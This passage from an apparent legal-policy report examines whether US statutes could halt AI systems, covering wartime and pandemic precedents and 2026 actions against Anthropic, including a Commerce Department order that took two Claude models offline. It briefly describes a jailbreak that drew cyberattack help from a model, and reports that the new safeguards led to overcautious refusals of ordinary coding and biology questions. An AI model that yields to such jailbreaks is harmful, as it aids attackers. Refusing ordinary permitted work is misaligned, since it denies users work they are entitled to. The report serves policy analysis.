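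Foreign manufacturers also complained. In April 2021 the head of the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker by volume, publicly appealed to President Joe Biden to allow exports of American raw materials. The administration denied that it had banned exports, but suppliers had to fill rated American orders first, which could leave little to export. In June the administration removed the ratings from three vaccines that regulators had not authorized in the United States, to free supplies for other manufacturers.

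Tepezza production stopped for months because the government's orders took priority at the factory, although no official had set out to stop it and no order mentioned the drug. In principle the government could displace AI training in the same way, by placing rated orders for most of a data center's computing power. But it would need a real use for that much computing and would have to pay for it, so the method would not suit an official who only wanted to stop the training.

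### Whether allocation can forbid an activity

A priority order requires a company to do certain work first, but the company may use its remaining capacity as it likes. So if the act can be used to halt AI systems directly, the authority most likely has to come from the allocation power.

The Act's wording gives the government a decent argument that it could use allocation orders to halt AI. The president may allocate materials, such as chips, and facilities, such as data centers, on whatever conditions he considers necessary. Under the Commerce Department's rules, an allocation order can direct a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or prohibit it from using certain materials or facilities. FEMA's export rule is a recent example of officials using allocation to forbid something.

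Congress took much of the wording of the Defense Production Act's allocation provision from the wartime statute that the War Production Board relied on when it closed the gold mines in 1942. In October 1950, a few weeks after the Act passed, the Commerce Department used it to ban the construction of bowling alleys, dance halls and other places of amusement. Congress therefore had some reason to expect that allocation would include prohibitions, and it has renewed the power many times since.

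However, all of these prohibitions were meant to save something for a more important use. The bowling alley ban saved steel and copper, the export rule saved respirators for American hospitals, and even the gold mine order was supposed to free miners and equipment. Allocating something ordinarily means deciding who gets it, but officials who halted a training run because the resulting model might be dangerous would have no other use in mind for the chips. The Commerce Department's rules also reserve allocation for cases where priority orders can't meet defense needs, or could do so only by severely disrupting the economy, and a dangerous model does not create a shortage.

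The government could answer that the act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure. If a model were attacking power stations or hospitals, cutting off its computing power would plainly protect them. The government could also avoid the extra finding about scarce materials by directing its order at one company, since Congress required that finding only for control of general distribution. These arguments are respectable in an obvious emergency but much weaker for a precautionary ban on training large models, which would look more like a new regulatory program than an allocation of supplies.

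A judge would also notice that Congress let the requisition power expire and never replaced it. Similar history counted against Truman in the steel case. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court said that an agency claiming a power of great economic and political importance must point to clear authorization from Congress. The allocation clause is broad, but it does not clearly authorize banning a technology. A court might well uphold a short order against one system that was already causing harm, but it would probably strike down an open-ended ban on training.

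Biden used the act in 2023 to require AI developers to share safety test results with the government, and Trump repealed that order at the start of his second term. Collecting such information would help officials locate the systems they wanted to halt, but it would not give them the power to order a halt. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic. Joel Dodge, an industrial policy lawyer quoted by the Associated Press at the time, said the government had never used the act to dictate a company's terms of service or to make a company produce something it considered unsafe. An order to stop offering a product would be even further from the act's usual purpose.

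### When the act expires

Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and two recent lapses, one from October 1990 to August 1991 and another in October and November 2025. A law passed in November 2025 revived the act until January 30, 2026, and the annual defense bill then extended it to September 30.

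Congress changed that date to December 11, 2026, in section 2004 of a stopgap spending law. The Senate passed the law 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and it took effect when the president signed it on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* that on December 3, eight days before the deadline, Senate leaders were still trying to combine another stopgap with the annual defense bill. Either bill could extend the date again, but Congress had passed neither.

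The 2025 lapse suggests what would happen if Congress missed the deadline. Federal agencies could not issue new rated contracts or add ratings to unrated ones, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's analysis, *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. They could arguably still place rated orders under contracts that already had ratings. If an AI company received its first allocation order during a lapse, the order would not rest on an existing rated contract, and the company would have a strong case against it in court.

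Legislators disagree about how long the act's next renewal should last and what should change. Representative Palmer's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed a simple extension to September 2031. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted that a short extension would give members more time to consider substantive amendments. One critic, Grabow (2026), argues in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have turned a tool for mobilizing industry in wartime into one for intervening in the economy generally.

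A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would limit the president's control over the general distribution of a material in the civilian market to one year. The president could add up to 180 days by personally reporting to Congress that national defense required it. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June contained the same limit. If the limit became law, a halt that worked by controlling who could obtain AI chips would have to end after about eighteen months, unless Congress provided another authority.

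Some sections of the Defense Production Act, including section 707 and the one on voluntary agreements, have no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Voluntary agreements let competing companies make joint plans for the national defense under government supervision, and give them a defense against antitrust claims. FEMA set one up for medical supplies in August 2020, and Trump invoked the same power in June 2026 to increase munitions production, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. AI developers willing to pause together but worried that antitrust law forbids it could ask for a similar agreement. The government would first have to find a threat to national defense, and any company could decline to join.

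## Pandemic orders that stopped activity

While the White House used the Defense Production Act to get ventilators and masks made, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ordered some private businesses to stop certain activities. In March 2020 it barred cruise ships from sailing, and in September it barred landlords from evicting tenants who had not paid their rent. Both orders rested on section 361 of the Public Health Service Act of 1944, which lets the agency make regulations it judges necessary to keep communicable diseases from entering the country or crossing state lines. Cruise companies complied almost completely, but compliance with the eviction order was patchy, and the Supreme Court ended that order after nearly a year.

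### The cruise ships

In February 2020 health officials identified more than 700 infections among the passengers and crew of the *Diamond Princess*, a cruise ship quarantined in Japan. On March 13 the cruise industry's main trade group announced that its members would stop sailing from US ports for 30 days. CDC's *No Sail Order and Suspension of Further Embarkation* (2020), issued the next day, covered ships that could carry at least 250 people overnight but exempted any company that had voluntarily suspended its cruises. At first, the order therefore bound only the minority of companies that had not done so. It also protected the others from losing customers to a competitor that kept sailing. AI developers willing to pause would probably want the same protection.

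A ship under the order could not take on passengers, or even move to another berth, without the Coast Guard's approval. The order was easy to enforce because cruise ships are too big to hide and cannot do business without a port. The 1944 act also required the Coast Guard to help enforce quarantine rules, so the CDC did not have to recruit inspectors.

The agency renewed the order in April for up to 120 days, and again in July. By then it had counted outbreaks on 99 of 123 ships. The trade group had extended its own suspension, but CDC (2020) explained that some operators were not members and had made no similar promise. In April, after the cruises had stopped, nearly 80,000 crew members were still aboard ships off the American coast, and many waited weeks or months to get home.

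At the end of October the CDC replaced the ban with a "conditional sailing order". Companies had to test their crews, set up laboratories on board, make agreements with ports and run practice voyages with volunteer passengers before they could apply for a certificate. Like the banks in 1933, cruise lines needed a license to reopen, but the process took far longer than the week it took for the banks. The first large ship to carry paying passengers from a US port left Florida on June 26, 2021, more than fifteen months after the original order.

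Florida, whose ports depended heavily on cruises, had sued in April 2021. On June 18 Judge Steven Merryday ruled that the CDC had probably exceeded its authority. He found that the government had often detained individual ships to control disease, but had never held a whole industry's fleet for so long. An appeals court suspended his ruling on July 17 but reversed itself six days later. After that, the rules were only recommendations for ships using Florida's ports.

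The large cruise companies kept following the recommendations anyway. Norwegian, one of them, sued Florida for the right to demand proof of vaccination, which state law forbade. The companies needed passengers to believe that cruises were safe, so they had a commercial reason to accept strict rules. As with the railroads and telephones in 1919, a state challenged federal control while the companies mostly stayed out of court. A state whose economy depended on data centers might challenge an AI halt in the same way.

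### The eviction moratorium

Congress banned some evictions in March 2020, but the ban expired in July. On September 4 the CDC issued a broader one. Landlords could not evict a tenant for unpaid rent if the tenant signed a declaration of financial hardship. The tenant still owed the rent, and landlords could still evict for other reasons, such as crime on the premises. An individual landlord who broke the rules risked a fine of up to $250,000 and a year in jail.

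In practice the CDC's eviction order depended on local courts, because a lawful eviction normally requires a judge. There were thousands of these courts, and their judges did not answer to the CDC. Judges disagreed about whether a landlord could dispute a tenant's declaration or remove a tenant whose lease had run out. Tenants who had never heard of the declaration got no protection. In Texas, the state supreme court let its own instructions for applying the federal order expire in March 2021, and many local judges resumed evictions.

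Federal courts also disagreed about the CDC's eviction moratorium. Courts in some places that had found the original order unlawful were already refusing to enforce its successor before the Supreme Court acted, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Blocks Enforcement of the CDC's Eviction Moratorium* (2021). Whether a landlord could evict depended on the county, while a cruise company had to satisfy the same Coast Guard at every US port.

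The CDC's eviction moratorium probably still kept many people housed. A study in *JAMA Network Open*, described in the Associated Press' *Landlords want to be paid for pandemic losses* (2026), found that homelessness rose 11 percent in a typical state in 2022 and estimated that it would have risen 20 percent without state eviction bans. The estimate covers bans in 43 states, many of which outlasted the federal one, so it does not measure the CDC order's effect.

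### The Supreme Court and the major questions doctrine

Congress extended the CDC's eviction moratorium for one month in December 2020, and the agency then extended it three times on its own authority. In May 2021 a federal judge in Washington ruled the moratorium unlawful but suspended her ruling during the appeal. The landlords asked the Supreme Court to lift the suspension, and on June 29 it refused by one vote. Justice Brett Kavanaugh believed the moratorium was unlawful but voted with the majority because it was due to end in a few weeks. He wrote that any further extension would need a new law.

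Congress did not pass a law extending the eviction moratorium. On August 3 the CDC nevertheless issued a new order, limited to counties where the virus was spreading quickly. President Joe Biden acknowledged that most of the legal scholars he had consulted expected it to fail in court, but said the lawsuit would give the government time to distribute more rental assistance. The Supreme Court ruled for the landlords 23 days later, on August 26, by six votes to three in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021). Courts might tolerate a short AI halt with a fixed end, as the Court had tolerated the earlier moratorium, but officials could not expect them to do so twice.

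The statute's opening words favored the CDC, since they allow whatever measures it judges necessary. The majority relied on the next sentence, which gives examples such as inspection, fumigation and the destruction of contaminated animals. These measures act directly on the disease, while an eviction ban works only indirectly, by keeping people from moving in with others. The majority called the statute "a wafer-thin reed on which to rest such sweeping power". It asked whether a statute that covered evictions would also let the CDC order free grocery deliveries, or make manufacturers give people computers to work from home.

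The Court expected Congress to "speak clearly" before an agency could exercise power this large, as JURIST's *US Supreme Court strikes down CDC moratorium on evictions* (2021) reported. Under this rule, called the major questions doctrine, a court first asks whether an agency is claiming power over an issue of vast economic and political significance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Major Questions Doctrine* (2022). If so, the agency loses unless Congress has clearly given it that power. The moratorium counted as major because it covered at least 80 percent of the country, cost tens of billions of dollars and intruded on landlord-tenant law, which states normally control.

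The Court had used similar reasoning in 2000 to stop the Food and Drug Administration from regulating tobacco as a drug. In January 2022 it blocked a workplace safety rule that would have required more than 80 million people to be vaccinated or regularly tested. It has never explained exactly how important an issue must be before the doctrine applies. The doctrine might not apply to an order affecting one small developer, but it almost certainly would apply to an order shutting down a hosted model with hundreds of millions of users.

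Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting with two colleagues, thought it far from obvious that the CDC lacked the power, and objected to deciding the matter without full argument while the virus was spreading. A practical objection to the doctrine is that Congress often writes emergency laws in broad terms because it cannot foresee the emergency, and demanding specific words makes those laws less useful in the situations they were written for. Nobody in 1944 could have listed every measure a future epidemic might require. The majority answered that a statute with no limit would let an agency do almost anything, and the grocery example makes that concern hard to dismiss.

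The doctrine's reach remains unsettled. In February 2026 the Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize tariffs, but the justices split on the doctrine, as Venable's *Supreme Court Invalidates IEEPA Tariffs with Justices Split on Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) explains. In the vaccination case, Justice Neil Gorsuch and two others wrote that even if the statute had clearly authorized the rule, it would probably have been unconstitutional because it put no meaningful limits on the agency. A law that let a regulator halt any AI system it considered dangerous, without defining the danger, would invite the same objection.

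### State closures and Tesla

Governors closed far more businesses than the federal government did. California ordered most of its residents to stay at home on March 19, 2020, and more than forty states issued similar orders. Governors relied on the police power and on state emergency laws. Courts at first deferred to them, often citing *Jacobson v. Massachusetts*, a 1905 Supreme Court decision upholding compulsory vaccination. Most orders exempted "essential" businesses, so companies argued about whether they qualified.

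No state had enough police to watch every shop and restaurant, so officials mostly asked for compliance, warned people who ignored the rules and occasionally threatened to take away a business's license. This worked in the spring of 2020, when owners and customers feared the virus and many people had begun staying home before any governor told them to, but it worked less well as the closures continued.

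Tesla kept its car factory in Fremont, California, which employed about 10,000 people, running for nearly a week in March after Alameda County ordered nonessential businesses to close. In early May Governor Newsom allowed manufacturers to reopen but let counties keep stricter rules, and the county told Tesla to wait. Elon Musk, the chief executive, sued the county on May 9 and threatened to move the company's headquarters to another state. On May 11 he announced that he was restarting production against the county's orders. He wrote that he would be on the line himself and asked that, if anyone was arrested, it be only him.

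No one arrested Elon Musk for reopening Tesla's plant in Fremont, California, against county orders. President Trump publicly backed Tesla, and within two days the county agreed to let full production resume the following week if the company took more safety measures. Tesla dropped its lawsuit on May 20. County records later showed about 450 infections among the plant's workers between May and December, though some workers probably caught the virus elsewhere.

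The county could have asked a judge for an injunction, and Musk would then have risked contempt, as John L. Lewis had in 1946. A Dallas judge did jail a salon owner, Shelley Luther, the same month for violating an order to close. Governor Greg Abbott, whose own emergency rules had shut salons, promptly removed jail as a penalty for breaking them, and the Texas Supreme Court ordered her release after two days. Officials knew where to find both Musk and Luther and had legal means to stop them, but lacked support from politicians above them. An AI company with many employees and a famous chief executive could apply the same political pressure, especially if the governor and the president disagreed about the halt.

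### Who paid for the closures

Most business owners who sued for compensation lost. Pennsylvania's supreme court held in April 2020 that the governor's closure order was a temporary use of the police power and did not take anyone's property. The US Supreme Court had reasoned similarly about the gold mines in *Central Eureka*. Congress lent businesses about $800 billion and forgave most of the loans, but the amounts depended mainly on payroll, and companies that had never closed could apply.

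Landlords have done better against the federal government. They sued over the CDC's eviction moratorium in the Court of Federal Claims, arguing that it had taken their right to remove people from their property. The government had defended the moratorium as lawful in 2021, but it now replied that only authorized acts can be takings and that the Supreme Court had shown this one was unauthorized. The court agreed and dismissed the case in 2022.

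In *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2024), two of three Federal Circuit judges disagreed. Judge Sharon Prost wrote that an act can be "authorized" for the purposes of a takings claim even if it is unlawful, as long as officials were acting within the general scope of their duties. The CDC met that test because it had been trying in good faith to carry out a public health statute. She also held that the landlords had alleged a physical taking. The Supreme Court had found a physical taking in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), where California required farms to admit union organizers for a few hours a day, and a tenant who stays for months without paying is a larger intrusion. The government relied on *Yee v. City of Escondido* (1992), which had treated limits on evicting mobile home owners as ordinary regulation, but the park owners in that case had already agreed to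 rent out their land and could still evict tenants who did not pay.

Judge Timothy Dyk argued in dissent that only Congress can commit public money, so people harmed by an unauthorized order should ask a court to stop it and cannot seek compensation from the government afterwards. He warned that the government might owe more than $50 billion. His view has some support in the steel case, where the Supreme Court noted doubts about whether owners could recover compensation after an unlawful seizure.

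The full appeals court declined to rehear *Darby* by seven votes to three in June 2025, and the government let its deadline for going to the Supreme Court pass that November, according to *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry's Moratorium Lawsuit Win* (Poist, 2025), written for a landlords' association. By September 2026 there were 2,633 claims and settlement talks were under way, the trade publication Multifamily Dive reported. The landlords' lawyer expected about $1 billion, or roughly $380,000 per claim. The two sides are still arguing over how to calculate the losses, including how long the moratorium effectively lasted, since crowded courts delayed evictions after it ended.

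No court has yet found that the government owes the money. The 2024 ruling decided only that the landlords' complaint, if true, described a taking. Tenants' advocates argue that landlords already received much of the $46.5 billion in federal rental assistance, which could affect what they recover. In August 2026 a federal judge in Seattle dismissed a similar suit over state and city eviction bans, because appeals courts have generally not treated landlord and tenant rules as physical takings, according to Law360's *Wash. Landlords' COVID-19 Eviction Moratorium Suit Tossed*.

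An order to switch off AI systems would not put anyone on the developer's property, so on that point it looks more like the gold mine closure than the moratorium. But *Darby* would make it harder for the government to defeat a claim by arguing that its order was illegal.

### New limits on governors

Voters and legislators tried to take emergency powers back from governors in 2020 and 2021. Michigan's legislature refused to extend Governor Gretchen Whitmer's state of emergency past April 30, 2020, so she relied on a 1945 law that had no time limit. On October 2, the state supreme court held that she had lacked authority under the newer emergency law after April 30. It also struck down the 1945 law, by four votes to three, because it gave the governor lawmaking power with too few limits. Her health department reissued many of the restrictions within days under a separate public health statute.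 The legislature repealed the 1945 law the following year after opponents collected enough signatures to force a vote.

Pennsylvania's legislature voted in June 2020 to end Governor Tom Wolf's emergency declaration, but the state supreme court ruled that the resolution needed his signature. Legislators responded by proposing two constitutional amendments, which voters narrowly approved in May 2021. An emergency declaration in the state now expires after 21 days unless the legislature extends it, and the legislature can end one sooner by a simple majority, without the governor's agreement.

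Kentucky limited many emergency orders to 30 days unless the legislature approved an extension, and Ohio let its legislature cancel such orders. These laws apply to emergencies generally, so they could restrict a governor who used emergency powers to halt AI systems. A Pennsylvania governor could still act within hours, but would have three weeks to persuade the legislature that the danger was real.

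## Government orders to AI developers in 2026

In 2026 federal officials tried to use some of these older powers against Anthropic. In February the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude on the Pentagon's terms. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled the company a security risk. In June a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide for almost three weeks.

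### The Pentagon's demand

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That fall the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its restrictions and let the armed forces use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the ones on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

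Judge Rita Lin later described the dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told officials that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that legislators had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns understandable but said he had other vendors, who had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the military. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made the Pentagon's case more strongly, arguing that depending on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in military operations.

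On February 24 Hegseth gave Amodei until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If he refused, the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors, or it might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential to it.

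### Changing the contract or changing the model

Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the act's reach depended on whether Hegseth was demanding the same model without the contractual restrictions or a version of Claude retrained to remove the restrictions from the model itself.

On the contract, the government could argue that it was asking for an existing product on different terms, which the president could set under his allocation power. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions were part of the service and that it sold Claude to no one without them. It could also cite its right to refuse a buyer who rejected its usual terms, but the Commerce Department can override that right. Rozenshtein thought the argument was close but that the breadth of the allocation power favored the government.

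Retraining looks much more like an order for a new product. The Defense Production Act defines services to include developing critical technology, which supports the government's case. But James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein quotes, believes Congress would have had to state clearly that companies must supply things they do not ordinarily make. In 2015 and 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, and a magistrate judge in New York refused to order it in one of those cases. The FBI had relied on a general statute about court procedure, so the government would have had a stronger case under the Defense Production Act. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if courts treat a developer's training decisions as expression, a question they have not settled.

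No court had to answer these questions, because Hegseth did not carry out this threat. Rozenshtein had suggested that Hegseth might not need to win in court if the threat alone changed Anthropic's behavior. But on February 26 Amodei announced that the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

### The blacklisting in court

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company. The General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, suspended Anthropic's models the same day. Trump's order was easy to enforce because the agencies were customers and could stop using Claude without Anthropic's help.

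The Pentagon based its formal designations on two statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts. The California case concerned the designation made under Section 3252, a 2010 procurement law. Lin temporarily blocked that designation on March 26, and the government appealed a week later, according to a brief that Anthropic (2026) filed in the other case. On August 27 she ruled for the company on most of its claims.

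Lin found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing them, in violation of the First Amendment, and had punished it without first giving it the process the Fifth Amendment requires. She held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in Section 3252, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. Hegseth also had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum dated March 2, after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. On March 4 its author, Under Secretary Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about a possible contract, writing that "we are very close here".

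In 1919 the US Supreme Court refused to consider President Wilson's motives for taking over the telephone lines. Lin had to consider motives because a retaliation claim depends on them, and Hegseth's post accusing Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" became evidence against him. If officials publicly attacked an AI company and then halted its models, the company could also claim retaliation, even if the danger was real. The lack of a prior hearing would probably matter less in a genuine emergency, since Lin stressed that the government had shown no urgency.

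The Pentagon based its other designation on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, under which challenges go to the federal appeals court in Washington. On April 8 that court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court reasoned that the financial risk to one company was "relatively contained", whereas suspending the designation would have meant judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war.

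The court upheld this designation 2–1 on September 25. The 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority held that Anthropic did so by training Claude not to perform certain tasks. The company's intentions made no difference to the majority. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissent, which said the act does not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The majority's reading is very broad, because all the large developers train their models to refuse some requests.

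On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. For now, the designation under the 2018 act remains in force, while Lin's permanent injunction blocks the other one. The designation still in force is poorly suited to halting AI, because it lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work but leaves Anthropic free to sell to everyone else.

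### The letter of June 12

On June 2 Trump signed an executive order inviting AI companies to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release. A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Claude Mythos 5, which went to a smaller group, is the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. The administration had tried and failed to prevent the release, according to an Axios report cited in the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*.

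Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. The letter ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including those it employed. American export controls can apply inside the country because the government may treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national there as a "deemed export".

Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign nationals. An internet address may show roughly where someone is, but not their nationality, so the company shut off both models for everyone. Simon Willison, a programmer who was sending a request to Anthropic's servers about once a minute, lost access to Fable 5 at 9:59 p.m., 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

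Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger in detail. Officials apparently believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, traces the order to Amazon researchers who had used the model to get information on carrying out a cyberattack. The article discloses that one of the people behind it sits on Amazon's board.

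Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. It said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and the company said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same. Before the launch, testers, including the US government, had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a jailbreak that worked broadly. The company argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release a new model.

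That last point is persuasive if Anthropic described the jailbreak accurately. But the company had a strong commercial interest in playing it down, and was only inferring which report had prompted the order. The government may have known more than it told Anthropic. Officials also had reason not to publish instructions for a cyberattack, although they could have given the company a written explanation in confidence.

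### How the models came back

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected government organizations. Lutnick wrote that talks with Anthropic had produced "significant progress" and that the company had committed to work with officials on standards for security assessments. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards against the technique the Amazon researchers had found. Fable 5 became available worldwide again on July 1.

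The new safeguards blocked some cybersecurity requests and passed them to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Users soon complained that Fable 5 was refusing basic biology questions and restricting ordinary programming work. Anthropic acknowledged that some routine coding would go to the older model and promised to get better at telling misuse from legitimate requests.

The Pentagon would have had difficulty forcing Anthropic to change Claude in February, but in June the Commerce Department got the company to change a product by keeping it off the market until the two sides agreed. The Treasury had similar leverage over the banks in 1933, when it decided which ones could reopen. But the Treasury was acting under a law Congress had just passed, and bankers knew they had to show their banks were sound. Anthropic had to negotiate without any published standard for returning its models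 to the market.

### Whether the shutdown was a good precedent

It is unclear whether the June order was lawful. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced. Anthropic negotiated instead of asking a court to block the order, and the department withdrew it after eighteen days.

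The government's best argument is that Congress has let the Commerce Department control exports of sensitive technology, and that a model that can help attackers find software flaws is sensitive. But people who use a hosted model never receive its weights, so a court would have to decide whether giving them access exports the technology or only provides a service. Export controls also usually restrict future sales, whereas this order withdrew a product already in use. The scale of the shutdown might lead a judge to demand clearer authority from Congress, as the Supreme Court did in the eviction moratorium case.

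Because the order was based on nationality, it also gave the department no clear power over American users, who lost access only because Anthropic could not separate them from foreign users. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider checking the nationality of people who use advanced models. If developers build such checks, Americans will keep their access under a similar order, including any who want to carry out cyberattacks. Export controls would then do little against a model that is dangerous in anyone's hands.

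The shutdown was much more successful as a test of enforcement. One company controlled access to both models and could cut off customers worldwide in an evening. It also had other models to sell and a strong reason to stay on good terms with the department that could lift the order. A company whose only product was the banned model would have been more likely to fight the order.

Anthropic does not control every copy of its models. In the Pentagon case it gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a Claude model after the military has deployed it. The June order did not need to cover such copies, because it concerned foreign nationals. To stop a model everywhere, officials would have to send orders to the government's own agencies as well as to the developer.

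Customers tolerated the shutdown, which was short. Anthropic apologized for the disruption, and businesses that had built Fable 5 into their software could switch to Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model. Much of the reported complaining came after Fable 5 returned, and was about the new restrictions and Anthropic's plan to charge subscribers more for using the model. If all advanced models were halted, customers would have no comparable substitute, so their mild reaction in June is weak evidence of how they would respond.

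Users in allied countries lost access on the same terms as users in hostile ones. *Fable's Return and Fallout* predicts that foreign governments will respond by developing their own models or turning to suppliers in less restrictive countries. Eighteen days was too short to show whether they would, but a long American halt would give them a much stronger reason to do so. The critic Gary Marcus also warned that shutting Chinese-born researchers out of advanced models could persuade some to return to China.

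Congress neither approved nor stopped the order. Four days after the shutdown, the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) described Congress as "missing in action" on AI oversight and pointed out that only Congress could create and fund an independent authority to test or license models. The AI Kill Switch Act, the bill to let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, came later. Anthropic, which had just lost its newest product, objected to the way officials had used their power but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in a statute.

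### Existing law and an unpublished framework

The administration considers the Defense Production Act and other existing laws sufficient, as Trump said in September (reported by Phillips). The June shutdown partly supports this view, because his officials took a widely used model offline without going to Congress. But they did it with export controls and a cooperative company. The Defense Production Act has still not halted a model, and the supply chain laws could not stop Anthropic from serving the public.

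The White House has otherwise relied on voluntary arrangements, such as its accord with six AI companies. The companies promised to hire outside auditors, who might find a dangerous model sooner, but that promise does not give the government authority to shut the model down.

Trump's June executive order is also voluntary. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reported that he had rejected an earlier draft with a 90-day review, and that the final version expressly authorizes no mandatory licensing or approval of new models. If a company released a model against officials' advice, they would need some other legal authority to act. The Commerce Department's letter, sent ten days after Trump signed the order, showed developers what authority they might use. OpenAI gave the government a preview of its GPT-5.6 models before releasing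 them widely in July, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes that preview as mandatory.

The administration finished the detailed framework for these reviews by its August 1 deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration would not disclose what the framework contained or who had seen it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that by September a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking the White House to publish the framework, and that the preview had largely left out open-source developers.

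Some of the contents have leaked. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays an Axios report, based on three sources, that the reviews cover advanced models with private weights but exempt open-source ones. During the 30 days, the company's own employees can make only limited use of the model. If this is right, companies that take part are already accepting a short, partial halt before each major release. The exemption would also leave out the models that are hardest to recall, because anyone may have downloaded their weights.

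On October 13 the framework was still unpublished. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a de facto licensing system and noted that it was unclear which models it covered, who could read it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Radio operators in 1917 knew from their licenses under what circumstances the president could close their stations. A developer that has not seen the framework cannot know what would lead officials to hold back its model, and would struggle to show a judge that officials had broken their own rules.

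## Chokepoints and the AI activities a halt order could reach

The Commerce Department could take two Claude models offline in one evening because a single company controlled access to both. Most other AI activities would be harder to stop. The earlier American halts give some idea of how much harder, since some applied to a few companies and others to millions of people.

### Why some halts held

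A halt was easier to enforce when there were few operators, officials had a register of them, and violations were easy to see. It was also easier when the operators all depended on one input or controller, could not easily carry on in some other way or place, and were willing to stop.

| Halt | Few operators | Register | Visible violations | Common input or controller | No easy substitute | Willing operators | Did it hold? |
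|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio transmitters, 1917 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Mostly |
| Radio receivers, 1917 | No | No | No | No | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Banks, 1933 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Private gold, 1933 | No | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Gold mines, 1942 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Civilian flights, 2001 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
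| Cruise ships, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evictions, 2020 | No | No | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| State business closures, 2020 | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | At first |
| Two Claude models, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

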